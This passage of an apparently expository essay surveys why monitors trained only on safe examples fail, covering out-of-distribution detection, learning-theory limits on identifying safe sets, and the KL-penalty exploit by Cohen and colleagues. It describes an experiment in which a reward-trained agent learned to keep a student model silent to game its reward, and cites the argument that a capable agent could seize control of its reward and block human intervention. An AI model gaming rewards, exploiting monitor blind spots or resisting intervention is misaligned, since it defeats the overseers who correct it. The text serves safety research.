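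Newer image generators have the same weakness. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave the highest likelihoods to simple images with plain backgrounds. They measured detection with the AUROC, which is the probability that a test scores a random foreign image as more foreign than a random familiar one. A perfect test has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Using low likelihood to detect images of house numbers gave an AUROC of 0.105, so the test rated the house number as less foreign than the CIFAR-10 image about 90% of the time.

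### What a test of familiarity should measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that such failures have no simple fix. To decide whether x is foreign, one needs the ratio

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of the familiar data supplies only the denominator. Even a perfect model of those data can therefore be a poor detector. In one of their examples, familiar numbers come from a normal distribution centred on 0 and foreign numbers from one centred on 2, both with variance 1. The correct model of the familiar data has its centre at 0, so it gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is much more likely to be foreign. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its centre far to the left gives lower density to larger numbers throughout the relevant range, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the best possible.

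Density also depends on the choice of units or coordinates, whereas the ratio does not. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides evenly spread between 1 and 3 cm. Every cube has the same probability density if an engineer measures side length, but the smallest cubes have nine times the density of the largest if the engineer measures volume. The same density threshold could therefore flag large cubes when volume is measured and no cubes when side length is measured.

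How foreign an input looks also depends on the level of detail the model learns. Li and colleagues imagine training data with equal numbers of dogs and cats, but 1,000 breeds of dog and only 10 of cat. A model that learns the frequency of each breed will give a typical dog a probability 100 times lower than a typical cat, making the dog look more foreign. If the user wants to detect other kinds of animal, the model should ignore breeds.

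Most of the paper is about classifiers. Many detectors treat a classifier's uncertainty as a sign that an input is unfamiliar, but a small network trained to tell cars from trucks confidently labelled dogs as trucks, because training had not required it to learn what distinguishes dogs from vehicles. Another detector measured how far a network's internal features for an image were from its features for the training images. With a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, this detector barely distinguished dogs from the familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

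Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data or knowledge, is an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. With unlimited familiar data, a classifier would become certain of its weights and this uncertainty would disappear, even though unfamiliar images would still exist. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 ways of measuring uncertainty on images that many people had labelled. The methods that best identified avoidable errors were largely different from those that best detected unfamiliar images, and in some comparisons the best method at one task was among the worst at the other.

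### The case for typicality

The 2019 paper by Nalisnick's group proposed a test that also flags images whose likelihood is too high. The test computes the average −log p for a batch of one or more images and measures how far it is from the average for the training data. It flags the batch if this distance exceeds a threshold set using held-out familiar images. The test detected the foreign images in several cases where likelihood had failed. The paper acknowledges that the test can miss foreign data whose typical set lies inside the model's own.

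Li and colleagues accept that typicality is closer to what matters than density, but object that it can be defined in many ways. In the earlier example of the standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the centre looks atypical if we measure distance from the centre, which is 0 there but about 55 for a typical sample. It looks typical if we average the coordinates instead, since this average is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The likelihood-based test accepts the point whose coordinates are all 1, because its distance from the centre is exactly √3,072, or about 55. But the average of its coordinates is 1, which is about 55 standard deviations from the expected value of 0.

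One answer to this objection is to test several properties at once. The generator that Bomatter and colleagues used can run backwards and turn an image into noise. If the image is familiar, the result should look like 3,072 independent draws from a normal distribution. Their method checks whether the values have the right spread and whether they form regular patterns. It would immediately reject the point whose coordinates are all 1. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, the tests had these AUROCs:

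| Test | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 0.105 | 0.496 |
| Likelihood corrected for image complexity | 0.782 | 0.615 |
| Typicality | 0.790 | 0.421 |
| Noise test | 0.946 | 0.671 |

The noise test is a clear improvement, but it would still rank a face and a familiar photograph in the wrong order about a third of the time. It also gave high scores to some familiar images with large plain backgrounds, which the generator failed to turn into proper noise.

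Researchers still disagree about why likelihood fails. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) question the explanation from typical sets and blame errors in the models' estimates. If no house number could have come from the source of CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) found that a more general typicality test worked well with such models, and concluded that the failures do not prove that the models are badly wrong. *SCOPED* (2025) applies typicality to diffusion models.

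Some poor results also come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as unfamiliar. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Faulty tests can also make a detector look better than it is. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of CIFAR-10 with faces, in which the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.502 once one set of images was no longer blurry from being enlarged.

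### The case for likelihood ratios

Other researchers estimate the missing numerator. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained one model on the familiar data and a second on copies with some of the values, typically 10–20%, replaced at random. The noise destroys the shapes of objects but preserves general features such as large plain areas. Dividing one model's likelihood by the other's largely cancels the effect of these features. For CIFAR-10 and house numbers, this raised the AUROC from 0.095 to 0.931.

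They also tried the method on short stretches of bacterial DNA, treating recently discovered classes of bacteria as foreign. The ordinary likelihood depended heavily on how many of the letters were G or C, which varies between bacteria for reasons unrelated to whether a class is new. Using the ratio instead raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755. However, they chose the amount of noise using other foreign data, such as grey versions of the photographs. They report that simulated foreign data can be used instead.

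*Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) tries to make likelihood itself work for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It proves that making unfamiliar inputs more random widens the gap between their likelihood and that of familiar inputs, and confirms the effect on ten pairs of data sets.

Neyman and Pearson proved in 1933 that, at a given rate of false alarms, no test catches more foreign cases than one based on the ratio. But this holds only for the true ratio, which depends on the foreign distribution. If the foreign coins are two-headed, the ratio for the record of 100 heads is 1 / 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, so the record looks foreign. If they are fair, the ratio is 0.5¹⁰⁰ / 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁶, so the same record looks familiar.

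Anyone who uses a ratio therefore has to guess what the foreign data will be like. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses a substitute set of outliers. *Trust The Typical* (2026) points out that methods that compare a fine-tuned language model with its base model assume the base model covers every anomaly. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath proved that no method can guarantee better results than chance without some assumption about which foreign distributions matter. The results of Ren and colleagues show that detection can work when such an assumption is roughly right.

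Even the true ratio would not measure danger. Paplhám and colleagues note that it does not depend on how much harm a wrong prediction causes, so it is the same whether a mistake spoils a photo album or kills a patient. In experiments in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, several detectors scored pictures of butterflies as more foreign than familiar images with small changes designed to fool a classifier. An engineer who investigated the most foreign inputs first would therefore check the butterflies before the images designed to cause errors.

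### The argument for a safe-only monitor

The argument for building a monitor from safe examples alone has three premises:

1. Safe behaviour is concentrated. Nearly all the safe actions that will occur in use lie in a limited region, and the training data show where it is.
2. Unsafe behaviour falls outside this region.
3. The trained model can measure whether a new case is outside.

If all three hold, a monitor that flags everything outside the region will catch most unsafe actions and raise few false alarms.

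The new cup and the smoking toaster both cast doubt on the first premise. With the toaster, the right response is something the demonstrators never did. Suppose an engineer sets a monitor to flag 1% of safe actions, and the robot then moves to a kitchen where 30% of the objects have new colours. If the monitor flags every action on an object with a new colour, its false-alarm rate rises to about 31%. Broader training data would help, but would also enlarge the region in which the monitor accepts every action.

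The second premise may not hold for the leak, because the monitor may receive the same input for a leak as for honest work. A better detector using the same input cannot solve this. If 40% of unsafe actions look exactly like safe ones in everything the monitor receives, and the monitor flags 1% of safe actions, it can catch at most about 60% of the unsafe ones. The premise may also not hold for the lever if the monitor scores the arm's movement without a view of the worker's hand.

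If a camera shows the hand, the lever case satisfies the second premise but may still fit the third poorly, because the data do not determine what a policy should predict the first time a hand appears in the machine. The vase case fits the first two premises well, but fits the third poorly once the robot is closer to the vase than any demonstrator was. The house-number example shows that a model's score can be wrong even when a person can easily tell that the data are foreign.

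Choosing what the monitor measures can support one premise while weakening another. A monitor that ignores colour accepts the green cup, which supports the first premise. But it also accepts a robot putting a plastic cup on a glowing red hob, because without colour the hob looks the same as a cold one. To decide when colour matters, the engineer needs to know something about danger that the safe recordings may not contain.

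## What safe examples alone can prove

Some of these problems come from imperfect sensors and models. Learning theorists have studied an idealised case in which the learner sees every relevant detail of an action, all its examples are safe, and it has unlimited time to compute. Even then, safe examples may not be enough to find the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, depending on which boundaries the learner has to consider.

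### Gold's game

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked whether a learner could work out a language from correct sentences alone, if nobody ever pointed out an incorrect one. His mathematics treats a language simply as a set, so "the language" can equally be the set of safe actions. The game works like this:

1. There is a list of candidates L₁, L₂, L₃, …, which may be infinite. Each candidate is a set of actions that might be exactly the safe ones. The learner can check whether a given action belongs to a given candidate.
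2. An adversary, an imaginary opponent who stands for the worst case, secretly picks one candidate as the true safe set K.
3. The adversary presents safe actions one at a time, in any order and with repeats if it likes. Every action in K must appear sooner or later, and no unsafe action ever does.
4. After each example the learner guesses a candidate. Nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

If hₜ is the learner's guess at step t, the learner identifies K in the limit when there is some step t* such that

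hₜ = K for all t ≥ t*

The learner does not have to detect when it has reached t*. A collection of candidates is identifiable if a single learner succeeds for every K in the collection and every order of examples.

A wrong guess that leaves out a safe action causes false alarms, but that action will eventually appear in the examples and refute the guess. Any other wrong guess contains every safe action and some unsafe ones, so it causes misses that no safe example can ever reveal.

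Dana Angluin proved in 1980 exactly when a learner can avoid getting stuck on a guess that is too large. Every candidate Lᵢ must have a tell-tale, a finite set Tᵢ of its own members such that

no candidate Lⱼ satisfies Tᵢ ⊆ Lⱼ ⊊ Lᵢ

Here ⊆ means "is contained in", and ⊊ means "is contained in but not equal to". Once the examples include the whole tell-tale of Lᵢ, the true safe set cannot be only part of Lᵢ.

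If the learner can compute the tell-tales, it can guess the first candidate on the list that contains all the examples so far and whose tell-tale is among them. A candidate that lacks some safe action is ruled out when that action appears. A candidate larger than K never qualifies, because the definition forbids its tell-tale from lying inside K. K therefore eventually becomes the first candidate that qualifies. If some candidate has no tell-tale, any finite set of examples from it also fits a smaller candidate, and an adversary can exploit this.

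### Multiples of an unknown number

Suppose actions are whole numbers and the safe ones are the multiples of an unknown number k, so the candidate sets are {k, 2k, 3k, …} for every k. The number k alone is a tell-tale for its set, because any other candidate that contains k consists of the multiples of a divisor of k, and so contains every multiple of k too.

The learner can compute the greatest common divisor of the examples. If k is 6 and the first example is 60, it guesses the multiples of 60. After 36 it guesses the multiples of 12, and after 90 the multiples of 6. The divisor is always a multiple of k, so the learner never accepts an unsafe number. Its only errors are false alarms, such as flagging 90 while its guess is 12. Each change at least halves the divisor, so a learner that starts at 60 changes its guess at most three times before it reaches 6.

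This is an instance of a more general rule, which is to accept only the tightest consistent set. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, call this set the closure of the examples:

⟨Sₜ⟩ = the actions that belong to every candidate containing Sₜ

where Sₜ is the set of examples up to step t. The true safe set is always one of the candidates containing Sₜ, so everything in the closure is safe. As long as the list of candidates includes the truth, a monitor that follows this rule never misses an unsafe action. A monitor that accepts anything more takes a risk, because any action outside the closure is unsafe according to at least one candidate that fits the data.

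### A limit that may not exist

Suppose an office agent exports customer records, and there may be a limit on how many it can safely export at once. The candidate sets of safe export sizes are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, one for each possible limit, plus the set of all positive whole numbers in case there is no limit.

The set of all the numbers has no tell-tale. If the largest number in a finite set of examples is 500, the examples also fit the smaller candidate {1, …, 500}. The adversary can therefore defeat any learner:

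1. It presents 1 again and again until the learner guesses {1}.
2. It then presents 2 again and again until the learner guesses {1, 2}.
3. It continues in the same way with 3, 4 and every later number.

If the learner at some stage never guesses {1, …, n}, the adversary keeps presenting n forever. The true set is then {1, …, n}, which the learner has failed to identify. If the learner guesses {1, …, n} at every stage n, the adversary eventually presents every number. The true set is then all the numbers, but the learner has guessed a finite set infinitely often.

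The difficulty comes from one candidate, the set of all the numbers. Without it, each remaining set {1, …, n} has the tell-tale {n}, and the learner can succeed by always guessing that the set ends at the largest number seen so far.

### Judging everything a policy might do

A developer may want to know whether any action a policy might take is unsafe. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied the equivalent question of whether any statement a language model might output is false. They call the set of true statements K and the set of possible outputs G. The same mathematics applies if K is the set of safe actions and G is the set of actions a policy might take.

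In the setup Karbasi and colleagues studied, a detector receives examples from K and can check whether a given action belongs to G. From some step on, it must always answer correctly whether all of G lies inside K. They proved that a detector can do this for a collection of candidates exactly when the collection is identifiable.

One half of the proof turns an identifier into a detector. At step t, the detector checks the first t actions on a list of all possible actions against the identifier's current guess. It outputs "unsafe" if any of these actions belongs to G but not to the guess. The output stays correct once the identifier has settled on K and the check has reached the first unsafe action in G.

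The other half builds an identifier from a detector. The learner runs the detector on each candidate as if that candidate were the policy's range of behaviour. The safe examples eliminate every candidate that omits a safe action, and the detector eliminates every candidate that contains an unsafe one, so only K remains.

In the export case, consider a policy that might export any number of records. It is safe only if there is no limit on how many records may be exported. The adversary shows the detector safe exports of 1 record until it answers "unsafe", then of 2 records until it answers "unsafe" again, and so on. If the detector eventually stops answering "unsafe", the examples never go past some number, and the detector is wrong if that number is the limit. If it never stops, the examples eventually include every number, so there is no limit and the detector wrongly calls a safe policy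 unsafe infinitely often.

The theorem is about judging a whole policy. For single actions, even a crude monitor that accepts only actions it has seen among the safe examples succeeds in the limit. It eventually accepts every safe action and never accepts an unsafe one, but it flags every new action, safe or not.

### Adding unsafe examples

Karbasi and colleagues also considered a detector that eventually sees every possible action, correctly labelled safe or unsafe. Such a detector exists for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be listed. It answers "safe" until it finds an action in G labelled unsafe, and "unsafe" from then on. If G contains an unsafe action, the detector will eventually see it with its label.

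This detector ignores both the candidates and the safe examples. It looks actions up in a growing list of those known to be unsafe, and it wrongly accepts the policy until the decisive label arrives. The paper presents the theorem as support for training on human feedback. That is reasonable as a general direction, but the proof does not show that a modest sample of unsafe examples would be enough, how many a detector needs, or what happens if some labels are wrong. A later section describes experiments on how much unsafe training data help in practice.

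Which unsafe examples the learner gets can matter more than how many it gets. In the export case, one unsafe number proves that there is a limit. A learner could guess "no limit" until it sees an unsafe number, then guess the largest safe number seen so far. It would succeed if it saw at least one unsafe number whenever a limit existed. A million examples of leaked passwords would not help it, because they don't show whether exports have a limit.

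*Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) studies a learner that receives examples from a target set P, which a model is meant to imitate, and from a harmful set H. The sets may overlap, and the safe set is the part of P outside H, so an example from P may later turn out to be harmful. Web text raises a similar problem, since a passage without a warning label may be harmless or may just be unchecked.

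They proved that no learner can always identify the safe set from such data. In their construction, P contains all the integers. The even numbers from 0 upwards are harmful and the positive odd numbers are safe. The learner must work out which negative numbers are harmful: none, those down to some limit, or all of them. The adversary waits until the learner guesses that all negative numbers are safe, then labels −1 harmful. Once the learner guesses that −2 and everything below it are safe, the adversary labels −2 harmful, and so on. As in the export case, the learner either fails to make a correct guess at some stage or makes wrong guesses forever. The harmful labels are always incomplete, so a number without one may be safe or may be labelled harmful later.

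### Acting safely without finding the boundary

A policy can act safely without identifying every safe action. For example, a pump might be safe at every whole-number temperature from some unknown minimum upwards, or at every whole-number temperature. The candidates are {0, 1, 2, …}, {−1, 0, 1, …}, {−2, −1, 0, …} and so on, and the set of all whole numbers. This collection is not identifiable, for the same reason as in the export case, so no detector can always determine whether a policy that uses every temperature is safe. But one recorded run at 5 degrees shows that every higher temperature is safe, because every candidate that contains 5 also contains all the numbers above it. A policy can therefore keep choosing new, higher temperatures forever without doing anything unsafe.

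Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that something similar holds for every countable collection of infinite sets. One algorithm can always reach a point after which it produces only new members of K, even if nobody can identify K. They call this generation in the limit. At step t, a simplified version of the algorithm does the following:

1. Among the first t candidates, it keeps those that contain all the examples so far.
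2. It marks each of these that lies inside all the earlier ones it has kept. The marked candidates are nested, each inside the one before.
3. It outputs a new action from the last marked candidate.

Any candidate that comes before K on the list and doesn't contain all of K lacks some safe action, so the algorithm rules it out when that action appears. Once all such candidates are gone and the algorithm has reached K on the list, it always marks K. Every candidate it marks later on the list is a subset of K, so its outputs are safe whichever of these it uses.

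The algorithm sometimes has to output actions that it cannot prove safe. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example where the safe set consists of evenly spaced numbers and any finite set of extras. Suppose the safe set is 10, 20, 30 and so on, plus 4 and 9. The closure never contains anything beyond the examples, because all of them might be extras. A learner can still succeed in the limit by taking the gap between the two largest examples so far and adding it to the largest. After 4 and 9 it outputs 14, which is unsafe, but after 20 and 40 it outputs 60, which is safe. It eventually stops making mistakes, but neither the learner nor an observer with the same data can tell when.

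Safe behaviour may also be narrow, because the algorithm of Kleinberg and Mullainathan can end up using only a small part of K. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that a generator cannot eventually become capable of producing every unseen member of K and nothing else when the collection is not identifiable. The proof covers a broad class of generators, including models that write one token at a time. If one of these generators had this ability, a learner could identify K by comparing the generator's range with each candidate. An imitator meant to reproduce the full variety of safe behaviour therefore faces the same obstacle as a detector, and complete labels remove it in both cases.

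Generation also becomes harder with the mixed data of Anastasopoulos and colleagues. They require the generator to produce new members of P outside H, and to output a stop signal if there are only finitely many or none. They proved that this is at least as hard as identification. A learner can compare two candidates A and B by running the generator with A as the target set and B as the harmful set. If A lies inside B, nothing safe remains and the generator outputs the stop signal. The learner can repeat this test to sort the candidates so that smaller sets come before the larger sets that contain them. It then guesses the first candidate that fits the data, which avoids the problem of guessing a set that is too large.

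The task becomes possible again if every combination of target set and harmful set leaves infinitely many safe options. The generator then assumes a small target set and a large harmful set, and chooses an output in the first but not the second. The paper's practical lesson is that a very broad definition of harm can make safe generation intractable, because it may leave nothing safe to produce.

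### Random data instead of an adversary

The limits on identification also hold without an adversary, which matters because nobody arranges real demonstrations to mislead a learner. Angluin showed in 1988 that collections that are not identifiable remain so when the examples are drawn at random from a fixed distribution over K. Kalavasis and colleagues strengthened this result by showing that, for any such collection and any learner, there is a safe set and a distribution for which the learner has at least a one-in-three chance of making wrong guesses infinitely often. Karbasi and colleagues report that the results on detection also hold for random data.

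The worst case is now a distribution in which some safe actions almost never appear. Suppose there is no limit on exports, but staff export more than ten records in only one in a billion exports. About 99.9% of the time, a million recordings will include no export of more than ten records, so they will look just like recordings made under a limit of ten.

Random examples do help with identifiable collections, where the chance of a wrong guess can fall almost exponentially with the number of examples. For example, if the safe numbers are the multiples of k, and the examples are random multiples from a long range, the greatest common divisor of five examples equals k about 96% of the time.

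Random data can also help with harder collections if the learner knows something about how often examples occur. Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, described a learner that can compute a lower bound on the probability of each string in each language. Suppose it knows that, whenever it is safe to export m records, staff do so at least once in 2ᵐ exports on average. If exporting 11 records were safe, the chance of not seeing it in 10,000 exports would be less than 1%, so never seeing it is good evidence that it is unsafe. But this requires a reason to expect that people will do everything that is safe, and there is no such reason for a harmless but pointless action such as tapping the wall three times with a spoon.

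### Guarantees without a deadline

Success in the limit may come too late to be useful. Kleinberg and Mullainathan illustrate this with two candidates, all strings and the strings of even length. A learner can identify the right one in the limit by guessing "even" until it sees a string of odd length. But no fixed number of examples is enough to settle the question, because any number of even-length strings fits both candidates. By contrast, they proved that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough to generate new valid strings forever, for any finite collection of candidates.

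With infinite collections, a generator can also keep making mistakes for a very long time. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) considers the case where everything is valid except an unknown finite set. Generation in the limit is possible in this case, but for any number of rounds T, the exceptions may be exactly the generator's first T outputs, so that every one is a mistake. An agent that keeps trying new actions could therefore do something forbidden every time, and could never tell this from its safe examples. Anastasopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Arenas and others that some simple classes of languages may require more examples than any computable bound.

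Requiring a generator to eventually stop making mistakes can also be too strict. Li, Raman and Tewari describe a collection where the possible outputs form ever larger blocks, each with at most one invalid member. No generator is guaranteed to stop making mistakes on this collection. But if the number of outputs is known in advance, a generator can choose a large enough block, stay inside it, and make at most one mistake.

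They also give bounds for more limited collections, based on the Littlestone dimension d. This is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on a learner that labels items one at a time and hears the right answer after each. For generation over T rounds, the number of mistakes is at most proportional to

d × log(1 + T/d)

With d = 10, going from 1,000 to 10,000 rounds raises this bound by only about half.

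### Knowing more about the candidates

Engineers usually know something about where the danger lies, which can make an otherwise impossible problem easy. If they know that any export limit would be at most 1,000, then {1,001} is a tell-tale for the set of all numbers, because a single safe export of 1,001 records shows that there is no limit. More generally, every finite collection of candidate sets is identifiable.

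A real neural network has a fixed number of weights and limited precision, so it can represent only finitely many sets. This result therefore applies to it, but there may be far too many sets for the result to help in practice. Suppose there are a million possible actions and any combination of them might be the safe set. The only tell-tale for a set is then the whole set, because any smaller group of its members is also a candidate. The learner would have to see every safe action before it could rule out all the smaller sets.

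A preference among candidate rules, such as the Bayesian priors over programs in the next section, ranks the rules but doesn't exclude any. A preference for simplicity can favour rules that miss unsafe actions. For example, "any number is safe" is a shorter rule than "any number up to 48,213 is safe", and no safe example can refute it.

Prior knowledge also has to be correct. If the safe numbers are all the multiples of 6 except 30, a learner that considers only complete sets of multiples will eventually accept 30. Choosing the tightest consistent set prevents misses only if the true safe set is among the candidates, and safe examples alone cannot show that it is.

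### Accepting some false alarms

Identification requires both false alarms and misses to eventually disappear. A monitor can still be useful without this if it never misses an unsafe action and flags only a few safe ones. In the export case, the tightest consistent set contains the numbers up to the largest one recorded. If safe exports come independently from a fixed distribution, the next one exceeds all n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). After 999 recordings, the monitor therefore flags the next safe export at most 0.1% of the time on average. This bound holds whether or not there is a limit, although no learner can always determine which is true.

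The same reasoning applies to a robot arm with seven joints, if each joint has a range of safe angles that doesn't depend on the other joints. The tightest consistent set is then a box with 14 bounds, the smallest and largest recorded angles of each joint. After 1,399 independent safe recordings, the next safe position falls outside the box with probability at most 14/1,400, or 1%. But if two angles that are harmless separately would together drive the arm into the table, the box may contain that position, and the monitor would accept it.

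Under weaker assumptions, a monitor that never misses an unsafe action can raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose every action is safe except for an unknown finite set. Any new action might be in that set, so the monitor can approve only the recorded examples. Most paragraphs a language model writes are new, so the monitor would flag nearly all of them.

A developer could instead tolerate some misses and ask only whether more than a certain share of a policy's possible actions are unsafe. Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether safe examples are enough to answer this easier question.

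## An ideal imitator in a situation without precedent

A Bayesian learner gives every candidate a weight, whereas the learners in Gold's game either keep a candidate or discard it. The Bayesian learner can therefore prefer simple rules without excluding complicated ones. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied an ideal imitator of this kind, which learns from people who can be trusted to avoid certain bad outcomes. They proved that in a new situation the imitator must give some probability to behaviour those people would never show, and that an agent trained to seek reward can exploit this.

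### Bayesian imitation

A Bayesian imitator starts with a list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability for every possible next action after any history. The imitator also has a prior, which is a starting weight for each model, and the weights add up to one. After each recorded action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights. Its own prediction is the weighted average

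ξ(action | history) = Σ w(ν | history) × ν(action | history)

where ν stands for a model and w(ν | history) for its current weight.

Suppose two models of a driver start with equal weight. One gives a probability of 0.9 to braking at a crossing, and the other gives 0.6. If the driver brakes at ten crossings, the 0.9 model ends up with about 58 times the weight of the 0.6 model. But if two models have given the same probability to every action so far, the ratio of their weights has not changed, however long the record is.

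Cohen and colleagues used a version called Solomonoff induction, which dates from the 1960s. The list contains every model that a computer program can express, and the prior is

w(ν) = 2^(−length of the program for ν, in bits)

Each extra bit in a program halves its starting weight. No computer can do this calculation exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely the longer it runs.

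### A penalty for departing from the imitator

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a reward. The reward rarely captures everything the designers want, so an agent that pursues it too well may behave badly. A common precaution, used in training ChatGPT, is to penalise the agent for departing from an imitator of human behaviour. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(agent || imitator) = Σ p_agent × log(p_agent / p_imitator)

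The sum covers every sequence of actions the agent might take, and in the theorem below these sequences span the rest of the agent's lifetime. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. An agent that always follows a plan to which the imitator gives a probability of 1/1,024 incurs a penalty of 10 bits. If the imitator gives the plan a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite, so the agent cannot follow that plan under any finite limit.

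However, the penalty measures distance from the imitator, not from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator never knocks over a vase, but the imitator gives this a probability of 1 in 1,000. The imitator's error by the usual training measure, the KL divergence from demonstrator to imitator, is only 0.0014 bits. An agent that behaves exactly like the imitator has no penalty, but the KL divergence from the agent to the demonstrator is infinite, because the agent sometimes knocks over a vase and the demonstrator never does.

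### Programs that change their behaviour after a new event

The theorem concerns an event E that has never happened before. Take any program on the imitator's list and build a longer one from it:

- if E has not happened yet, run the original program
- if E has happened, choose actions that earn a high reward

The extra length is at most

Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(vξ) + d

K is the length of the shortest program that computes something, and U is the reward function. The search for a good plan stops when it finds one whose expected reward exceeds a target v. The search needs the number vξ to do this, where ξ is the probability that the imitator assigns to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for the search and the "if" statements.

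The proof has four steps:

1. The longer program starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original.
2. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no recorded data can change this ratio.
3. The same is true of every program on the list. When E happens, the programs that switch to seeking reward therefore hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
4. The imitator therefore gives any later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that a reward-seeker gives it. The logarithm of the ratio between them is at most Δ, so the penalty for seeking reward from then on is at most Δ bits.

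If the extra description takes 40 bits, the switching programs have at least 2^−40 of the weight, or about one part in a trillion. The penalty is then at most 40 bits over the rest of the agent's lifetime. Over 10,000 steps, this averages at most 0.004 bits per step.

The penalty stops growing because the agent's own actions become part of the history. Suppose the original program gives each reward-seeking action a probability of 1/16, while the longer program gives it a probability of 1. Each such action multiplies the longer program's relative weight by 16, so after ten actions the two programs have equal weight. The penalty is then about 39 bits. As the imitator assigns more and more probability to further reward-seeking, all the agent's later actions add only about one more bit in total.

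The published formula divides Δ by log 2, although the proof gives a limit of Δ bits. If Δ is 40, the proof's limit is 40 × 0.693, or about 28 nats (natural units), whereas the formula gives 40 / 0.693, or about 58 nats. The printed bound is therefore correct but about twice as large as the one the proof gives. If the logarithms are to base 2, log 2 equals 1 and the two bounds agree.

The theorem shows that a policy can earn nearly the highest possible reward while incurring only a modest penalty. It doesn't show that such a policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue separately that a very capable agent could secure the most reward by taking control of whatever sets its reward and preventing people from intervening. The theorem also doesn't show that a limit below Δ would be safe, since Δ is only an upper bound on the penalty.

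### Why more data barely help

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the bound. More data can help only if the simple events have already occurred in it, so that the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. The number of bits grows slowly, because even the arrival of a particular time step counts as an event, and naming step t takes roughly log₂ t bits. A record a thousand times longer therefore adds only about 10 bits.

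Some large numbers have descriptions much shorter than their digits, as 10¹⁰⁰ does. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come after time t grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, even log log log t. That event may lie beyond any real agent's lifetime. But an agent has many other events to choose from, and it can imitate people until a suitable one occurs, saving nearly all of its penalty allowance for afterwards.

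This doesn't contradict Foster and colleagues' guarantee, which improves with every demonstration. Their guarantee covers an imitator that acts by itself in new runs of the same task, starting from the same distribution. Here the agent searches for weaknesses in the imitator's predictions.

### An agent that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument using Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model, as the imitator. They fine-tuned an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the original Mixtral played the student. After each student reply, a small language model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

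The agent had a fixed KL budget for each conversation, either 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). The researchers built this limit into the network because, when they tried the usual per-token penalty, it was either too weak to restrain the agent or too strong to let it learn. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward.

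With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5 each. Because the rewards were summed, many silent exchanges could earn more than a few friendly ones. For example, 30 silent exchanges would earn 15, while eight friendly ones would earn at most 8. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, and later ones used little. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the agent only partly succeeded in keeping the student silent.

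GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It chose the original model's teaching over the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and over the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%. It also rated the original more complex or unpredictable in 71% and 96% of pairs, respectively.

When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, the average penalty per token halved. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

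If the agent always follows a plan within a budget of 10 nats, Mixtral must assign that plan a probability of at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in as many as 1 in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, Mixtral overestimates the probability of this simple behaviour. But nobody counted such conversations, and the 10-nat agent was not always silent, so the estimate is rough.

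The experiment shows that an agent can incur a penalty once to move a real language model into an odd pattern of behaviour, and then continue the pattern with little further penalty. It didn't involve an unprecedented event, or test the claim that plans with high rewards are simple because they are optimal, as silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. Mixtral may also have continued the silences because Transformers tend to repeat patterns in their context, as induction heads do, without any general preference for short programs.

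### What a monitor would see

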